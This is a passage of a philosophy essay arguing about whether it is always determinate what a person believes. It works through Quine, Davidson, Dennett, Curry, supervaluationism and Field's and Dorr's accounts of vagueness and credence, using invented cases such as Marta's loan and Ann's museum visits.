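The idea goes back to *Word and Object* (1960), where W. V. O. Quine imagines a linguist translating the language of a people no outsider has met before. With no dictionary, the linguist has to rely on what the speakers say and do. They say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, so he writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached rabbit parts, and pointing at one means pointing at the other. He could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first he has to decide which of their expressions means "is the same as". A rival who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part" can translate that expression as "belongs to the same animal as".

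Quine concluded that different translations could fit everything the speakers were disposed to say. According to *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his thesis is that there would be no fact about which translation was correct, not just that we couldn't find out.

We often learn what people believe from the sentences they accept, so if it is unclear what a sentence means, it is also unclear what the speaker believes. Donald Davidson, who extended Quine's idea from translation to belief, gives an example in which a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (A yawl is a similar boat with its smaller mast further back.) The friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use "yawl" to mean ketch and be right about the boat. We could ask him to describe a yawl, but then we would have to interpret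 his description.

Davidson thought interpreters have to work out beliefs and meanings together, by assuming that speakers are mostly rational and right. He called this assumption the principle of charity. On his view, people believe whatever the most charitable interpretation of them implies they believe. Curry explains that this is the interpretation that makes them most intelligible as rational agents.

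### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Davidson agreed with Quine that more than one scheme of interpretation could be correct, but he thought this was harmless. We can give the temperature of freezing water as 32° Fahrenheit or 0° Celsius, and nobody concludes that temperature isn't real. A rule connects the scales:

F = 1.8C + 32.

With this rule we can convert any claim about temperature on one scale into an equivalent claim on the other, so people don't disagree about whether it is freezing just because they use different scales. Davidson thought we can similarly use different sentences of our own to capture the same facts about somebody else's thoughts.

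The comparison works well for the reference of words. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, reports that Davidson held that there is no fact about what our words refer to. Davidson asks us to suppose that everything has exactly one shadow. We can take "Wilt" to refer to Wilt and "is tall" to apply to tall things, or we can take "Wilt" to refer to Wilt's shadow and "is tall" to apply to the shadows of tall things. "Wilt is tall" is true in the same circumstances either way, so the choice makes no difference to whether a speaker who accepts the sentence is right.

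But Davidson needs every tie between interpretations to be like this. He held that there is always "a correct answer to the question whether or not someone has a certain attitude". On Curry's account, he reasoned that people who talk to each other about a shared world must have the idea of an objective truth about it, including about one another's beliefs. If two of them really disagree about what a third person believes, at least one must be mistaken. Interpreters may well have to assume this while they argue. It doesn't follow that the assumption is always true, since people can make the same assumption when they argue about whether a man is bald, even if he is a borderline case.

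### Two patterns in one person

Daniel Dennett accepted much of Davidson's picture but thought the comparison with temperature was flawed. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) starts with a grid of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, which produces five black bars, but a computer has changed some dots at random. Sending the grid dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the computer hasn't changed too many dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if such a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

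There can be more than one such description. Two people might see different patterns in the same data, disagree about which parts are noise, and both make money by betting on what comes next. Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are patterns of this sort in people's behavior. We can predict that someone will duck when we throw a brick at him by assuming that he will see it coming and want to avoid it, without tracing the light to his eyes or the signals through his nerves.

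Dennett then imagines Brown and Jones, who have rival interpretations of a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones doesn't. Dennett argues that even if she does, this wouldn't show that Brown understood her and Jones didn't. Brown has also made mistakes, for instance about whether Ella would order steak or lobster, and has put them down to noise. Jones can treat this mistake the same way. Some interpretations are wrong, and we can tell because their defenders have to make ever stranger excuses for them. But two interpretations of Ella could both be reliable in the long run and still disagree about crucial cases, and then, Dennett says, no deeper fact would show which one described her real beliefs.

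An invented example with numbers makes it easier to see what such a tie involves. Marta often lends money to her brother. Let p be the proposition that he will pay back the latest loan. On interpretation A, Marta believes p and is careful with her savings. On interpretation B, she believes that he won't pay, but she would rather lose the money than quarrel with him. Both explain why she lends it. Two interpreters use A and B to predict 100 of her choices, each between two options, with these results:

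| | B's prediction right | B's prediction wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A's prediction right** | 65 | 15 |
| **A's prediction wrong** | 15 | 5 |

Each interpreter predicts 80 choices correctly. Their predictions differ on 30 choices, and each gets half of those right. For instance, Marta counts on the money when she books a holiday, as A predicts, but leaves it out when she adds up her savings, as B predicts.

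Equal scores aren't enough for a tie. Suppose A were right whenever Marta was making plans and B whenever she was doing her accounts. A third interpreter who noticed this could be right about as many as 95 choices, and we should then prefer whatever account of Marta's beliefs explained the difference. Dennett therefore stipulates that the rivals' successes must show no pattern that either could use to improve.

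The tie also has to last. If A has been right about 800 of Marta's choices after 1,000, and B about only 760, then A was the better interpretation all along, and we just lacked the evidence to know it. For a real tie, A and B would have to do equally well over everything Marta would do in any circumstances. Nobody could check this, so we could never be certain that we had found a tie.

Davidson would look for such a reason by asking which interpretation makes her more intelligible. If her brother always repaid her, charity would favour A, because A would make her belief true. But suppose he repays about half of what he borrows. Then A makes her optimistic and prudent, while B makes her realistic and generous. Truth, consistency and sensible desires all help to make a person intelligible, and it isn't clear how much of one should compensate for a lack of another. *Measuring the Mental*, a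 paper about Davidson's analogy with temperature, concludes that indeterminacy of meaning largely comes from indeterminacy in rationality itself. If that is right, A and B wouldn't have to make her equally rational for her belief to be indeterminate. It would be enough that there was no fact about which made her more rational overall.

An interpretationist can say that Marta determinately believes p if she believes it on all the best interpretations, that she determinately doesn't if she believes it on none, and that otherwise it is indeterminate whether she believes it. This is more plausible than a rule that a defender of determinacy might propose, on which she determinately doesn't believe anything that she doesn't believe on every one of the best interpretations. Marta believes p only on A, and believes that her brother won't pay only on B, so under this rule she believes neither. By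 Salmon's definition, she has then suspended judgement. Neither interpreter thinks she has, and someone who thought so might expect her to ask about her brother's finances, which we can suppose she never does. The rule can therefore give Marta an attitude that fits her worse than either interpretation does.

Marta and Ella are both invented, and Dennett thought the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations was negligible in practice, though philosophically important. A merely possible tie between interpretations doesn't refute the Determinacy View if the view is only about agents who actually exist. But if the view is supposed to follow from what belief is, it has to hold for every possible agent, so one possible tie would refute it.

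### The priest and the deacon

Curry thinks that conflicting but correct attributions of belief do occur and sometimes matter in practice. In his example, a priest and a deacon discuss how to counsel a parishioner. She goes to mass every Sunday, recites the Creed and never misses a parish barbecue, but at Bible study she asks impertinent questions and says she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". The priest thinks that taking a thoughtful part in Church life is the surest sign of belief, so he says she believes that Jesus rose from the dead, and he wants to strengthen that belief. The deacon expects the faithful to accept what their pastors teach, so he says she doesn't believe it and needs to be persuaded. Curry stipulates that the two men agree about everything she thinks, feels and does.

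Most interpretationists would look for a standard that applies to both men. Davidson would ask which attribution makes the parishioner more intelligible, and Dennett would ask which way of interpreting people gives better predictions. The philosopher Bruno Mölder would ask how competent members of the community would describe her if they had all the available evidence. But Mölder doesn't specify which community counts, and the parish might describe her differently from the wider culture.

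Curry denies that there is any such standard. He points out that people attribute beliefs for many purposes besides prediction, such as judging one another, keeping one another in line and looking good in front of friends. He also cites research suggesting that people in different cultures learn to think about beliefs differently. This research makes it likely that differences like the one between the priest's and the deacon's standards are common, but it doesn't show that both standards are correct. To support that claim, Curry argues more generally that even if one way of attributing beliefs were more useful, this would give people a reason to adopt it but wouldn't show that those who use another are mistaken about the parishioner. Similarly, a bear may see a raspberry as a brighter red than we do, and so find it more easily, but we aren't wrong about how the raspberry looks to us.

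Curry concludes that the parishioner believes in the resurrection relative to the priest and doesn't relative to the deacon. This is relativity, and it isn't the same as there being no answer. Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, compares it to a peach's being nutritious. A peach is nutritious only in relation to the digestive systems of animals that eat it. Somebody who asks whether it is nutritious without saying for whom has asked an incomplete question, but once they name the animal there is a definite answer. Curry insists that belief, too, is usually and perhaps always determinate in relation to each interpreter. So he could accept a revised Determinacy View:

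> For every agent S, proposition p, time t and interpreter i, either it is determinate that S believes p at t relative to i, or it is determinate that S does not believe p at t relative to i.

He would reject only the original version, which doesn't mention an interpreter.

Suppose we know everything about how the bank customer, Marta and the parishioner are disposed to think, feel and act. We still can't say whether the bank customer believes that the bank opens on Saturdays when her credence is 0.85, because she is a borderline case. Under A, Marta clearly believes that her brother will pay, and under B she clearly doesn't, but even an interpreter whose standards are completely settled has no reason to choose A over B. The question about the parishioner has a definite answer once we choose the priest's standard or the deacon's. Naming an interpreter wouldn't settle the question about the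 bank customer or Marta.

These conditions can occur together. If the parishioner went to mass only every other Sunday, she might be a borderline believer even by the priest's standard. The revised Determinacy View would then also be false, unless his standard had a hidden sharp boundary.

Curry's view has the strange consequence that if the deacon comes round to the priest's way of thinking, he is right to say now that the parishioner believes in the resurrection, and was also right to deny that she did before, although nothing about her has changed. Curry accepts this. We could say instead that one man uses "believe" to mean taking part in a faith and the other uses it to mean accepting the faith's doctrines, and that the parishioner does the first but not the second. This would explain why both men seem right without making anything in her depend on who is describing her. Curry allows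 that if the two men set aside their general standards and described her in detail, they might agree that her attitude is sceptical but reverent.

Posłajko presses another worry as a dilemma. If what people believe depends on the judgements interpreters actually make, it is hard to see how those judgements could be false, but if only correct interpretations count, interpretation seems to add nothing. Curry can answer the first part by saying that interpreters set the standard but can still be mistaken about whether someone meets it. For example, if the parishioner were only moving her lips during the Creed, the priest might be wrong about her by his own standard.

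### Models, and beliefs that aren't real

Questions about what someone believes may also lack definite answers because attributions of belief simplify. In *Lack of Attitude* (2026), Crane proposes that these attributions are useful models of people's unconscious dispositions and don't describe lasting inner states. Like Schwitzgebel, he compares beliefs to character traits, but he doubts that attributions of either correspond exactly to anything stable in people. Scientific models are often idealised in this way. For example, economists may treat buyers as perfectly rational and fully informed, though no buyer is.

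If Crane is right, a model on which Marta expects her money back could be useful for some purposes, and a model on which she doesn't could be useful for others. It might then be a mistake to ask which model describes her real belief, because her dispositions wouldn't divide neatly into beliefs. But something can be idealised and still be determinate. Dennett defines the centre of population of the United States as the point with as many inhabitants to its north as to its south and as many to its east as to its west. There is no object at that point, but its position is definite. So we would need a further reason to think that two or more models of Marta's dispositions are equally good.

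Posłajko (2024), in *Unreal beliefs*, argues that beliefs exist but aren't real. In *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), a special issue of Studia Semiotyczne about the book, the editors explain that he counts something as real only if it belongs to a natural kind, a category like gold that reflects how nature is divided. A strict test requires every natural kind to reduce to fundamental physical properties. Looser tests require only that a kind's members share a cluster of properties for a common reason, so that what we learn about some of them probably holds for others. Posłajko thinks that beliefs fail both kinds of test and exist only in the undemanding sense that it can be true that someone believes something, just as it can be true that something is a chair, although chairs aren't a natural kind.

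In *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, Curry objects that the reasons for thinking that socially constructed beliefs exist are also reasons for thinking that they are real by Posłajko's own definition. The Determinacy View doesn't depend on who is right. Chairs aren't a natural kind, yet most things are definitely chairs or definitely not. Biological species are good candidates for natural kinds, but as one species gradually evolves into another, there may be no fact about which of them some animals belong to. Posłajko's view does remove one reason for expecting determinacy, because if beliefs aren't a natural kind, we can't expect a natural boundary to settle the cases that our use of the word "believes" leaves open.

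### Whether the brain would break the tie

A representationalist will object that Marta's brain determines what she believes. Either she has stored the information that her brother will pay her back or she hasn't, and we could find out which with a good enough scanner.

Dennett answers a similar objection about Ella. He grants that a close look at her just before she acted would have supported Brown's prediction, and that someone who studied her in enough detail might have predicted her decision much earlier. But that person would no longer be predicting her behaviour from her beliefs and desires. Similarly, somebody who knew everything about Marta's brain could in principle predict all 100 of her choices, including those that A or B gets wrong, but that wouldn't show that A's mistakes were noise and B's weren't.

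This answer assumes that nothing in the brain fits one interpretation much better than the other. Suppose the scanner found a representation that made Marta count on her brother's money, and tiredness explained all 20 choices that A got wrong. A would then describe why she acts as she does, while B would only happen to match most of her choices. Most of us would probably conclude that she believed he would pay. Dennett accepts that his argument depends on there being no such discovery. He says radical indeterminacy is a real possibility if Fodor is wrong to think that beliefs are structures in the brain that produce a pattern, which various kinds of interference then hide.

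To show how Fodor could be wrong, Dennett produces black bars on a grid in another way. He starts with dots scattered loosely around five positions, then repeatedly picks a small group of dots and makes them all match the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges appear, although he never told the computer to draw any. He and the philosopher Paul Churchland suspect that putting a complicated state of mind into words similarly makes it seem more definite than it is, because words are discrete. The dots show that an orderly pattern can come from a process that lacks the same order. Whether the brain works that way is an empirical question.

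Physical facts could also favour one interpretation even if there are no sentences in the brain. Millhouse (2022), in *Really Real Patterns*, proposes that a physical system fits a pattern better when it is easier to interpret the system faithfully as having that pattern. If the fit is good, a short computer program could interpret the system this way. If the program needed to work out A from Marta's physical states were much shorter than the one needed for B, we would have a reason to prefer A that didn't depend on anybody's purposes. But the length of a program depends somewhat on the programming language, so this test wouldn't settle cases where the difference in length was small.

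An interpretationist can deny that ordinary attributions of belief are about the brain, and so avoid depending on what scanners find. Curry distinguishes the attitudes we attribute to one another in everyday life from the inner states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs. He accepts that there is a definite fact about whether the parishioner has such an inner state, but he doesn't think this is what the priest and the deacon disagree about. He calls his view superficial, in the same sense as Schwitzgebel's superficialism.

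Curry (2018) argues in *Beliefs as inner causes* that psychologists have no evidence that people ordinarily think of beliefs as parts of a mechanism that produces behaviour. Like Schwitzgebel, he thinks we can explain an action by a belief without referring to an inner cause. Saying that his niece owned up to her mother because she believes her mother loves her unconditionally may mean only that she wouldn't have owned up without that belief. Curry seems right about what such explanations need to mention. But people who never mention a mechanism might still change their minds about what someone believes if they learned about one, so his argument doesn't show that discoveries about the brain would be irrelevant.

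Quine's reply would be more radical, since he thought that all the physical facts together, including facts about the brain, left translation open. A scanner would show patterns of activity, not English sentences, so we would still have to work out that a certain pattern meant that Marta's brother would pay. Representationalists hope to explain what such patterns mean by their connections to the rest of the brain and to the world. If they succeed, some facts about content won't depend on interpretation.

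So an interpretationist who thinks it is indeterminate whether Marta believes p has to hold that no standard for interpreting people makes A better than B. They also have to hold either that nothing in her brain corresponds much better to A than to B, or that it wouldn't matter if something did. The first option could turn out to be false. The second implies that even if we found the representation that makes Marta count on her brother's money, there would still be no fact about whether she believes he will pay.

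## What it would mean for a belief attribution to be indeterminate

Dispositionalists and interpretationists both conclude that there is sometimes no fact about whether a person believes something. A defender of the Determinacy View can fairly ask what this means and, if we accept it, what we should think about a person whose belief is indeterminate.

Ann tells visitors that the local museum is free on Sundays. She plans Sunday trips there, expects crowds because it is free, and would be surprised if somebody asked her to pay. But she never goes on a Sunday without enough cash for a ticket, and she has no other reason to carry it. Let p be the proposition that the museum is free on Sundays. To simplify, suppose that only five dispositions matter to whether someone believes p, namely the four that Ann has and the disposition to go without ticket money, which she lacks.

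### Four readings

Some philosophers would say that "Ann believes p" has no truth value. Normally, to say it is true that Ann believes p is just to say that she believes p. If we use "true" that way and say the attribution is neither true nor false, we contradict ourselves, because we are saying both that Ann doesn't believe p and that it isn't the case that she doesn't. So "true" has to mean something stronger here. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, points out that this stronger sense is just "determinately true", which leaves determinacy unexplained. It is also hard to see why someone who is sure that a statement isn't true should have any confidence in it. *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future* examines a similar view of statements about the future, finds that it creates puzzles about rational belief, and recommends looking for a different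 account.

"Ann believes p" might instead be true to a degree, say 0.8. *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (Keefe 2017) discusses Nicholas Smith's proposal that our confidence in a statement should equal the degree of truth we expect it to have. Someone who knew all about Ann should then have a credence of 0.8 that she believes p. This answer is clear, but the number is hard to justify. Ann has four-fifths of the dispositions, but they may not matter equally, and in Juliet's case there is nothing to count. On the most familiar rules for degrees of truth, an "or" statement is only as true as its truer half. "Ann believes p or she doesn't" would then be only 0.8 true, though it looks like a truth of logic.

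The indeterminacy might also come from the word "believes". In Field's example, people before Newton didn't distinguish an object's mass from its weight. On the surface of the Earth, an object with more mass also weighs more, so nothing in the use of "heavier than" settled whether it meant having more mass or having more weight. If an object on the Moon has more mass than one on Earth but weighs less, Field thinks there is no determinate fact about whether it is "heavier" in the old sense. Similarly, sincere judgement and everyday conduct usually agree, so our use of "believes" may never have settled which of them counts when they conflict, as they do in Juliet's case.

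Finally, the indeterminacy might come from the world. Dispositions concern what people would do in various circumstances, and there may not always be a fact about that. Field mentions the old question of whether Bizet and Verdi would both have been French or both Italian if they had been compatriots. Suppose there were similarly no fact about whether Ann would go without her cash if she were in a hurry. Then there might be no answer about Ann even if we stipulated that believing p requires all five dispositions. As I have described her, though, any exact rule about how many dispositions are required would settle her case, so the indeterminacy comes from the word "believes".

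The case against the Determinacy View needs only this kind of linguistic indeterminacy, even though it doesn't make anything about Ann herself indeterminate. The view says that it is always determinate whether someone believes something, and it uses "believes" with its actual meaning. If that meaning doesn't settle whether Ann has the belief, the view is false.

### Ann on three standards

Supervaluationists have a precise version of the linguistic reading. Suppose that there are three acceptable standards for making "believes p" precise. One requires at least three of the dispositions, another at least four, and the third all five. An attribution is determinately true if it is true on every acceptable standard, determinately false if it is false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate.

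| Dispositions a person has | At least 3 required | At least 4 required | All 5 required | Result |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | false | false | false | determinately doesn't believe p |
| 3 | true | false | false | indeterminate |
| 4 (Ann) | true | true | false | indeterminate |
| 5 | true | true | true | determinately believes p |

So it is indeterminate whether Ann believes p, and her case is an exception to the Determinacy View. But "Ann believes p or she doesn't" is true on all three standards, because each standard makes one half of it true, though not always the same half.

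This also answers an argument that Field calls Williamson's puzzle. Applied to Ann, it goes:

1. Ann believes p or she doesn't.
2. If she believes p, it is determinate that she does.
3. If she doesn't believe p, it is determinate that she doesn't.
4. So it is determinate that she does or determinate that she doesn't.

A supervaluationist accepts line 1 but rejects the combination of lines 2 and 3, because no standard makes both true. On the two more lenient standards, Ann believes p but it isn't determinate that she does, so line 2 is false. On the strictest standard, she doesn't believe p but it isn't determinate that she doesn't, so line 3 is false.

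A sentence containing an indeterminate attribution can still be determinately true or false. If Bob has only three of the dispositions, it is indeterminate whether he believes p, but "If Bob believes p, Ann does too" is true on every standard. Suppose that one acceptable standard goes by considered judgement and another by everyday conduct. On the first, Juliet believes that the races are intellectually equal, and on the second, she believes that they aren't. Each attribution is indeterminate, but "She believes both" is false on either standard. A supervaluationist who accepted only these standards would therefore have to reject Gertler's verdict that Juliet has both beliefs.

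Many people find it strange that an "or" statement can be determinately true when neither half is. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, suggests that such statements sound wrong because they invite the question "Which?" We might happily say that every star with a surface temperature between 3,000 and 5,000 kelvins is red or orange, but hesitate to say the same of Arcturus, which is one of these stars, because someone might ask which it is. If we knew only that some aliens' eyes were sensitive to longer wavelengths than ours, we could comfortably say that their sun must be red or orange, because we could answer "I don't know". This explains quite well why "Ann believes p or she doesn't" can sound unhelpful while still being true.

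What people say about borderline cases might count against supervaluationism in another way. According to the abstract of a keynote talk at an Australasian philosophy conference, AAP (2026), people seem fairly willing to accept apparent contradictions about a borderline case of "tall". We might likewise say that Ann does and doesn't believe p, and this claim is false on all three standards. But people who say this may only mean that she believes p in some respects and not in others, which isn't a contradiction.

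### Which standards are acceptable?

The table assumes that exactly three standards are acceptable. This creates a sharp boundary between people with two dispositions, who determinately don't believe p, and people with three, whose case is indeterminate. That boundary seems no easier to justify than a sharp boundary between believing and not believing.

The natural response is that "acceptable standard" is vague too. Perhaps it is indeterminate whether a standard that requires only two dispositions is acceptable. If that standard is acceptable, someone with exactly two is an indeterminate case, and if it isn't, they determinately don't believe p. So it is indeterminate whether they are an indeterminate case. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Field describes a person as "hopelessly indeterminate" when they are neither definitely a case of something, nor definitely not a case of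 it, nor definitely borderline, and he thinks this happens often.

Some philosophers regard higher-order vagueness as an illusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they cite how rarely people talk about borderline cases of borderline cases. Defenders reply that people also avoid repeating "million" or "know" because the results are confusing rather than meaningless. The defenders seem right that the way people talk doesn't settle the matter. Higher-order vagueness doesn't help the Determinacy View, because one clear example of an indeterminate case would refute the view even if we can't say exactly where the indeterminate cases begin.

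Field's more basic objection to supervaluationism is that its explanation of determinacy is circular. A standard that requires only one disposition is presumably unacceptable because it would count people as believing p when they determinately don't. But then we need to understand "determinately" before we can say which standards are acceptable. Field doesn't conclude that "determinately" is meaningless. We understand "not" even though we can't define it in simpler terms either. He thinks we should instead explain what it is to treat a question as having no determinate answer.

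### Why we don't say yes or no

Dorr explains this by how people communicate. Suppose a woman can see that a glass is between 60% and 70% full, and a friend who can't see it asks whether it is pretty full. "Yes" would make him expect a fuller glass and "no" an emptier one, so either answer would mislead him. "I don't know" would also mislead him, because he would think she couldn't see the glass well, though she could say it if he had asked whether the glass was at least 65% full. She might instead say "sort of" or "about two-thirds".

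Dorr uses an example to show how such a practice could develop. Two explorers signal to each other when they find a fruit tree. A hoot suggests a lot of fruit and a yelp suggests little. As long as they can't see each other, they have to make one noise or the other, even for a middling tree. Once one explorer can see when the other has found a tree, the finder can stay silent about middling trees to avoid misleading her partner. He comes to expect this, so hoots and yelps come to suggest that a tree isn't middling. She then has an even stronger reason to stay silent about one that is.

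We can explain our hesitation about Ann in the same way. If her friend asks whether she believes the museum is free on Sundays, answering "yes" suggests that she would go without ticket money, and answering "no" suggests that she wouldn't plan a trip around it. Someone who knows all five facts about her still has a reason to give neither answer.

But a reason to avoid saying "yes" doesn't show that "yes" is untrue. If a glass contains only a few drops of water and someone asks whether there is water in it, a bare "yes" would be misleading but true. A defender of the Determinacy View could say the same of "Juliet believes in equality". Dorr replies that the conventions of English allow us to say "yes" about the drops but not "no". On this account, a sentence is indeterminate when there is no such difference between asserting it and denying it. This would explain determinacy without the circle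 Field describes, provided we can distinguish linguistic conventions from good advice about what to say. That is difficult in Juliet's case, because philosophers who identify belief with considered judgement will say that denying she believes in equality breaks the conventions for "believes", and their opponents will say it doesn't.

### Confidence in an indeterminate attribution

Field thinks we should have little confidence in a claim that we regard as indeterminate, and equally little in its negation. On his proposal, a person's confidence in a claim is the probability of its being determinately true. Suppose a friend of Ann's thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she has all five dispositions, a 0.5 chance that she has four and a 0.2 chance that she has two. Using the standards in the table, the friend's confidence is

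0.3 that Ann believes p,
0.2 that she doesn't,
1 that she does or doesn't.

The first two numbers add up to only 0.5 because the friend has a credence of 0.5 that there is no determinate answer. Once she learns that Ann has exactly four dispositions, her confidence in each of the first two claims should fall to 0, and her confidence in the third should stay at 1.

This distinguishes the question about Ann from an ordinary question that nobody can answer. Someone might split their confidence evenly over an undiscoverable detail of the inside of a black hole because they think there is a fact about it. Field thinks it is a mistake even to speculate about a question with no determinate answer, and having no confidence in either answer is a natural way to avoid speculating. But his proposal makes it harder to express that Ann is closer to believing p than Bob, since we would have zero confidence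 in both attributions. We could still be certain that if Bob believes p, Ann does too.

Most people would find zero confidence too low, but Santorio and Williams prove in *Indeterminacy and Triviality* that it is hard to avoid. They start from the principle, which they call Certainty, that anyone who is certain of a claim should also be certain that it is determinate. This is plausible, since it would be odd to bet your house that Ann believes p while thinking there might be no determinate fact about it.

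Let A be "Ann believes p" and write det A for "it is determinate that A". Let Cr(A) be a rational observer's credence in A, and let Cr(B | A) be the credence she would have in B after learning A and nothing else. If Cr(A) is already 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise:

1. Cr(A | A) = 1, because after learning A she is certain of it. (Identity)
2. Her credences after learning A are still rational (Closure), so by Certainty, Cr(det A | A) = 1.
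3. If learning A would make her certain of something, she must already be at least as confident of it as she is of A (Bound). So Cr(det A) ≥ Cr(A).
4. If she is certain that A is indeterminate, Cr(det A) = 0, so Cr(A) = 0.

The same proof works for "Ann doesn't believe p". So an observer who is certain that it is indeterminate whether Ann believes p has to reject both claims completely.

Smith's proposal shows where the conflict arises. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that Ann has four dispositions or five, and that four would make A true to degree 0.8 and five to degree 1. The observer's credence in A is then 0.9, and her credence in det A is 0.5. By the usual formula, her credence in det A after learning A should be 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, but Certainty requires it to be 1.

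### Ways out of the proof

We could accept the conclusion, as Field does on Santorio and Williams's reading of him. They find this implausible as a general policy. Even if it is now indeterminate whether you will catch a train this afternoon, as some philosophers hold, you shouldn't be certain that you won't. The conclusion is easier to accept about Ann, because we already know everything relevant about her and aren't waiting for an event to settle the question.

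We can hardly reject Identity, since someone could then learn that Ann believes p without becoming certain of it. Rejecting Closure is more promising. Perhaps nobody ever learns just that Ann believes p, but only more definite facts, such as that she said the museum was free or left her money at home. But if her sister tells us that Ann believes it is free, what we learn seems to be as vague as the word "believes". Andrew Bacon has argued that what we learn from perception and testimony may generally be vague. Santorio and Williams also have a version of the proof in which the observer becomes only nearly certain of A. To block it, we would have to say that vague claims can't be learned even in this weaker way.

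We could instead reject Bound by giving up the usual formula for conditional credence when someone learns something indeterminate. Santorio and Williams say this is consistent with the rest of standard probability theory but still needs a philosophical justification.

Higher-order vagueness makes the remaining principle, Certainty, less compelling, since someone might be certain that a rose is red but slightly doubt that it is determinately red. But even if certainty about a claim requires only near-certainty that it is determinate, we still have to be nearly certain that indeterminate claims are false. Santorio and Williams also consider a weaker kind of determinacy, which requires a claim to be true on at least three-quarters of the acceptable standards. "Ann believes p" is true on two of our three standards and its negation on one, so neither is determinate even in this weaker sense. If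 certainty about a claim requires certainty that it is determinate in this sense, we again have to reject both.

I find rejecting Closure most plausible for Ann, because we usually learn what people believe from what they say and do. The puzzle also arises for "tall" and "red", so it gives no special reason to think that belief is determinate. Epistemicists avoid it by treating our uncertainty about Ann as ordinary uncertainty about a hidden fact, which is an advantage of their view.

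### Indeterminate knowledge

If knowledge requires belief, indeterminate belief can make knowledge indeterminate too. Suppose the museum is free on Sundays and Ann has read this on its website, so she meets every condition for knowing it except perhaps belief. On the two more lenient standards she believes p and knows it, but on the strictest she does neither. It is therefore indeterminate whether she knows p. If the museum has started charging on Sundays, she doesn't know p on any standard, though it is still indeterminate whether she believes it.

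A more surprising result concerns people who know all about Ann. Suppose that Carla knows everything relevant about her. According to the University of Leeds' *A puzzle about fuzzy boundaries*, much of the literature holds that when something is a borderline case, nobody can know which way it goes. If so, Carla doesn't know that Ann believes p, and doesn't know that she doesn't. But opponents of the Determinacy View say that nothing about Ann is hidden from Carla. Following Dorr, we can derive a contradiction:

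1. Carla doesn't know that Ann believes p.
2. Carla doesn't know that Ann doesn't believe p.
3. It is not the case that Ann believes p and Carla doesn't know it.
4. It is not the case that Ann doesn't believe p and Carla doesn't know it.
5. From 1 and 3, Ann doesn't believe p.
6. From 2 and 4, it is not the case that Ann doesn't believe p.

In response, Dorr refuses to accept that indeterminacy always rules out knowledge. He thinks it is indeterminate in such cases whether Carla knows that Ann believes p. Since knowledge requires belief, it is typically also indeterminate whether Carla believes that Ann believes p. Many people will object that when they regard a question as indeterminate, they find on reflection that they believe neither answer. Dorr suggests they may be misdescribing their own minds. For example, he would be inclined to answer "sort of" if someone asked whether he thought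 a two-thirds-full glass was pretty full.

A supervaluationist could instead accept that Carla is ignorant of something. On the lenient standards, Ann believes p and Carla doesn't know it, while on the strictest Carla doesn't know that Ann lacks the belief. So "There is something Carla doesn't know" is true on every standard. This keeps the common view that indeterminacy rules out knowledge, but then it is misleading to say that Carla knows everything about Ann. We would have to say instead that her ignorance doesn't come from a lack of evidence, so no investigation would remove it.

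### Reasoning from vague beliefs

In *Vague beliefs and reasoning*, Keefe argues that vague beliefs are common and varied, and that recognising them helps us understand how we should reason. *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning* (Keefe 2021) asks whether the preface and sorites paradoxes can help explain each other. In *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, she compares a sorites series, where a few steps are harmless but many aren't, to her advice against combining many beliefs.

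We can apply this advice to beliefs that are themselves vague. Suppose that someone with a credence above 0.9 clearly believes a proposition, someone with a credence below 0.8 clearly doesn't, and the cases in between are borderline. The bank customer has a credence of 0.85 that her bank opens on Saturdays. She can safely infer that at least one bank opens at the weekend, because this can't be less likely than what she started from. But suppose she also has a credence of 0.85 that her salary will arrive by Friday, independently of the bank's opening hours. Her credence that both are true is

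0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72,

so she clearly doesn't believe that both are true. Someone who reasons from vague beliefs of this kind therefore has to be careful much sooner than someone who is nearly certain of what she believes. She can still reason about what would follow if both were true, or conclude that both probably are.

This advice doesn't suit every vague belief, because how we should reason from a belief depends on why it is vague. Juliet has strong evidence that the races are intellectually equal, and her conflicting expectations don't weaken it. She should draw more conclusions from that evidence than she does, for instance that a black student's insightful comment is no reason for special surprise. If a prompt clearly brings back Konstantin's surname to the man who has half forgotten it, he can rely on it for as long as he remembers it.

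### Is this just a refusal to say more?

A defender of the Determinacy View may suspect that people call a case indeterminate when they haven't described it fully. Sometimes this is true. If we knew only that Ann carries cash on Sundays, we would have no reason to conclude that there is no fact about whether she believes the museum is free, since she might carry the cash to buy lunch.

But we have ruled out other reasons for the cash, and we know which of the five dispositions she has. Someone who says it is indeterminate whether she believes p can give this whole description and add that it doesn't settle the question. This further claim would be wrong if, for example, the meaning of "believes" required all five dispositions, or if belief depended on a stored representation that we hadn't mentioned.

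Field makes a similar point about physics. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no experiment could show whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous. Lorentz thought there was a fact about it anyway and Einstein didn't, and nearly everyone has taken this to be a real disagreement. In the same way, two people could agree about everything Ann would say, do and feel, while one thinks there is a further fact about whether she believes p and the other thinks there isn't.

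## What everyday attribution of belief requires of an answer

We might make progress on the disagreement about Ann by asking why we attribute beliefs. If we needed a "yes" or "no" answer in every case to explain what people do, take them at their word or blame them, that would be some reason to think there always is one.

### What we want from an attribution

We expect an attribution of belief to help explain what someone does and predict what she will do next. In attributing beliefs, we give weight to what she sincerely asserts. If a colleague tells us the meeting has moved, we normally conclude that she believes it has. We expect an attribution to fit what she would say about her own opinions, since we need a good reason to tell someone that she doesn't believe what she says she believes. We also use attributions to decide what to praise or blame people for. A man who serves nuts to an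 allergic guest has done something much worse if he believed the guest was allergic.

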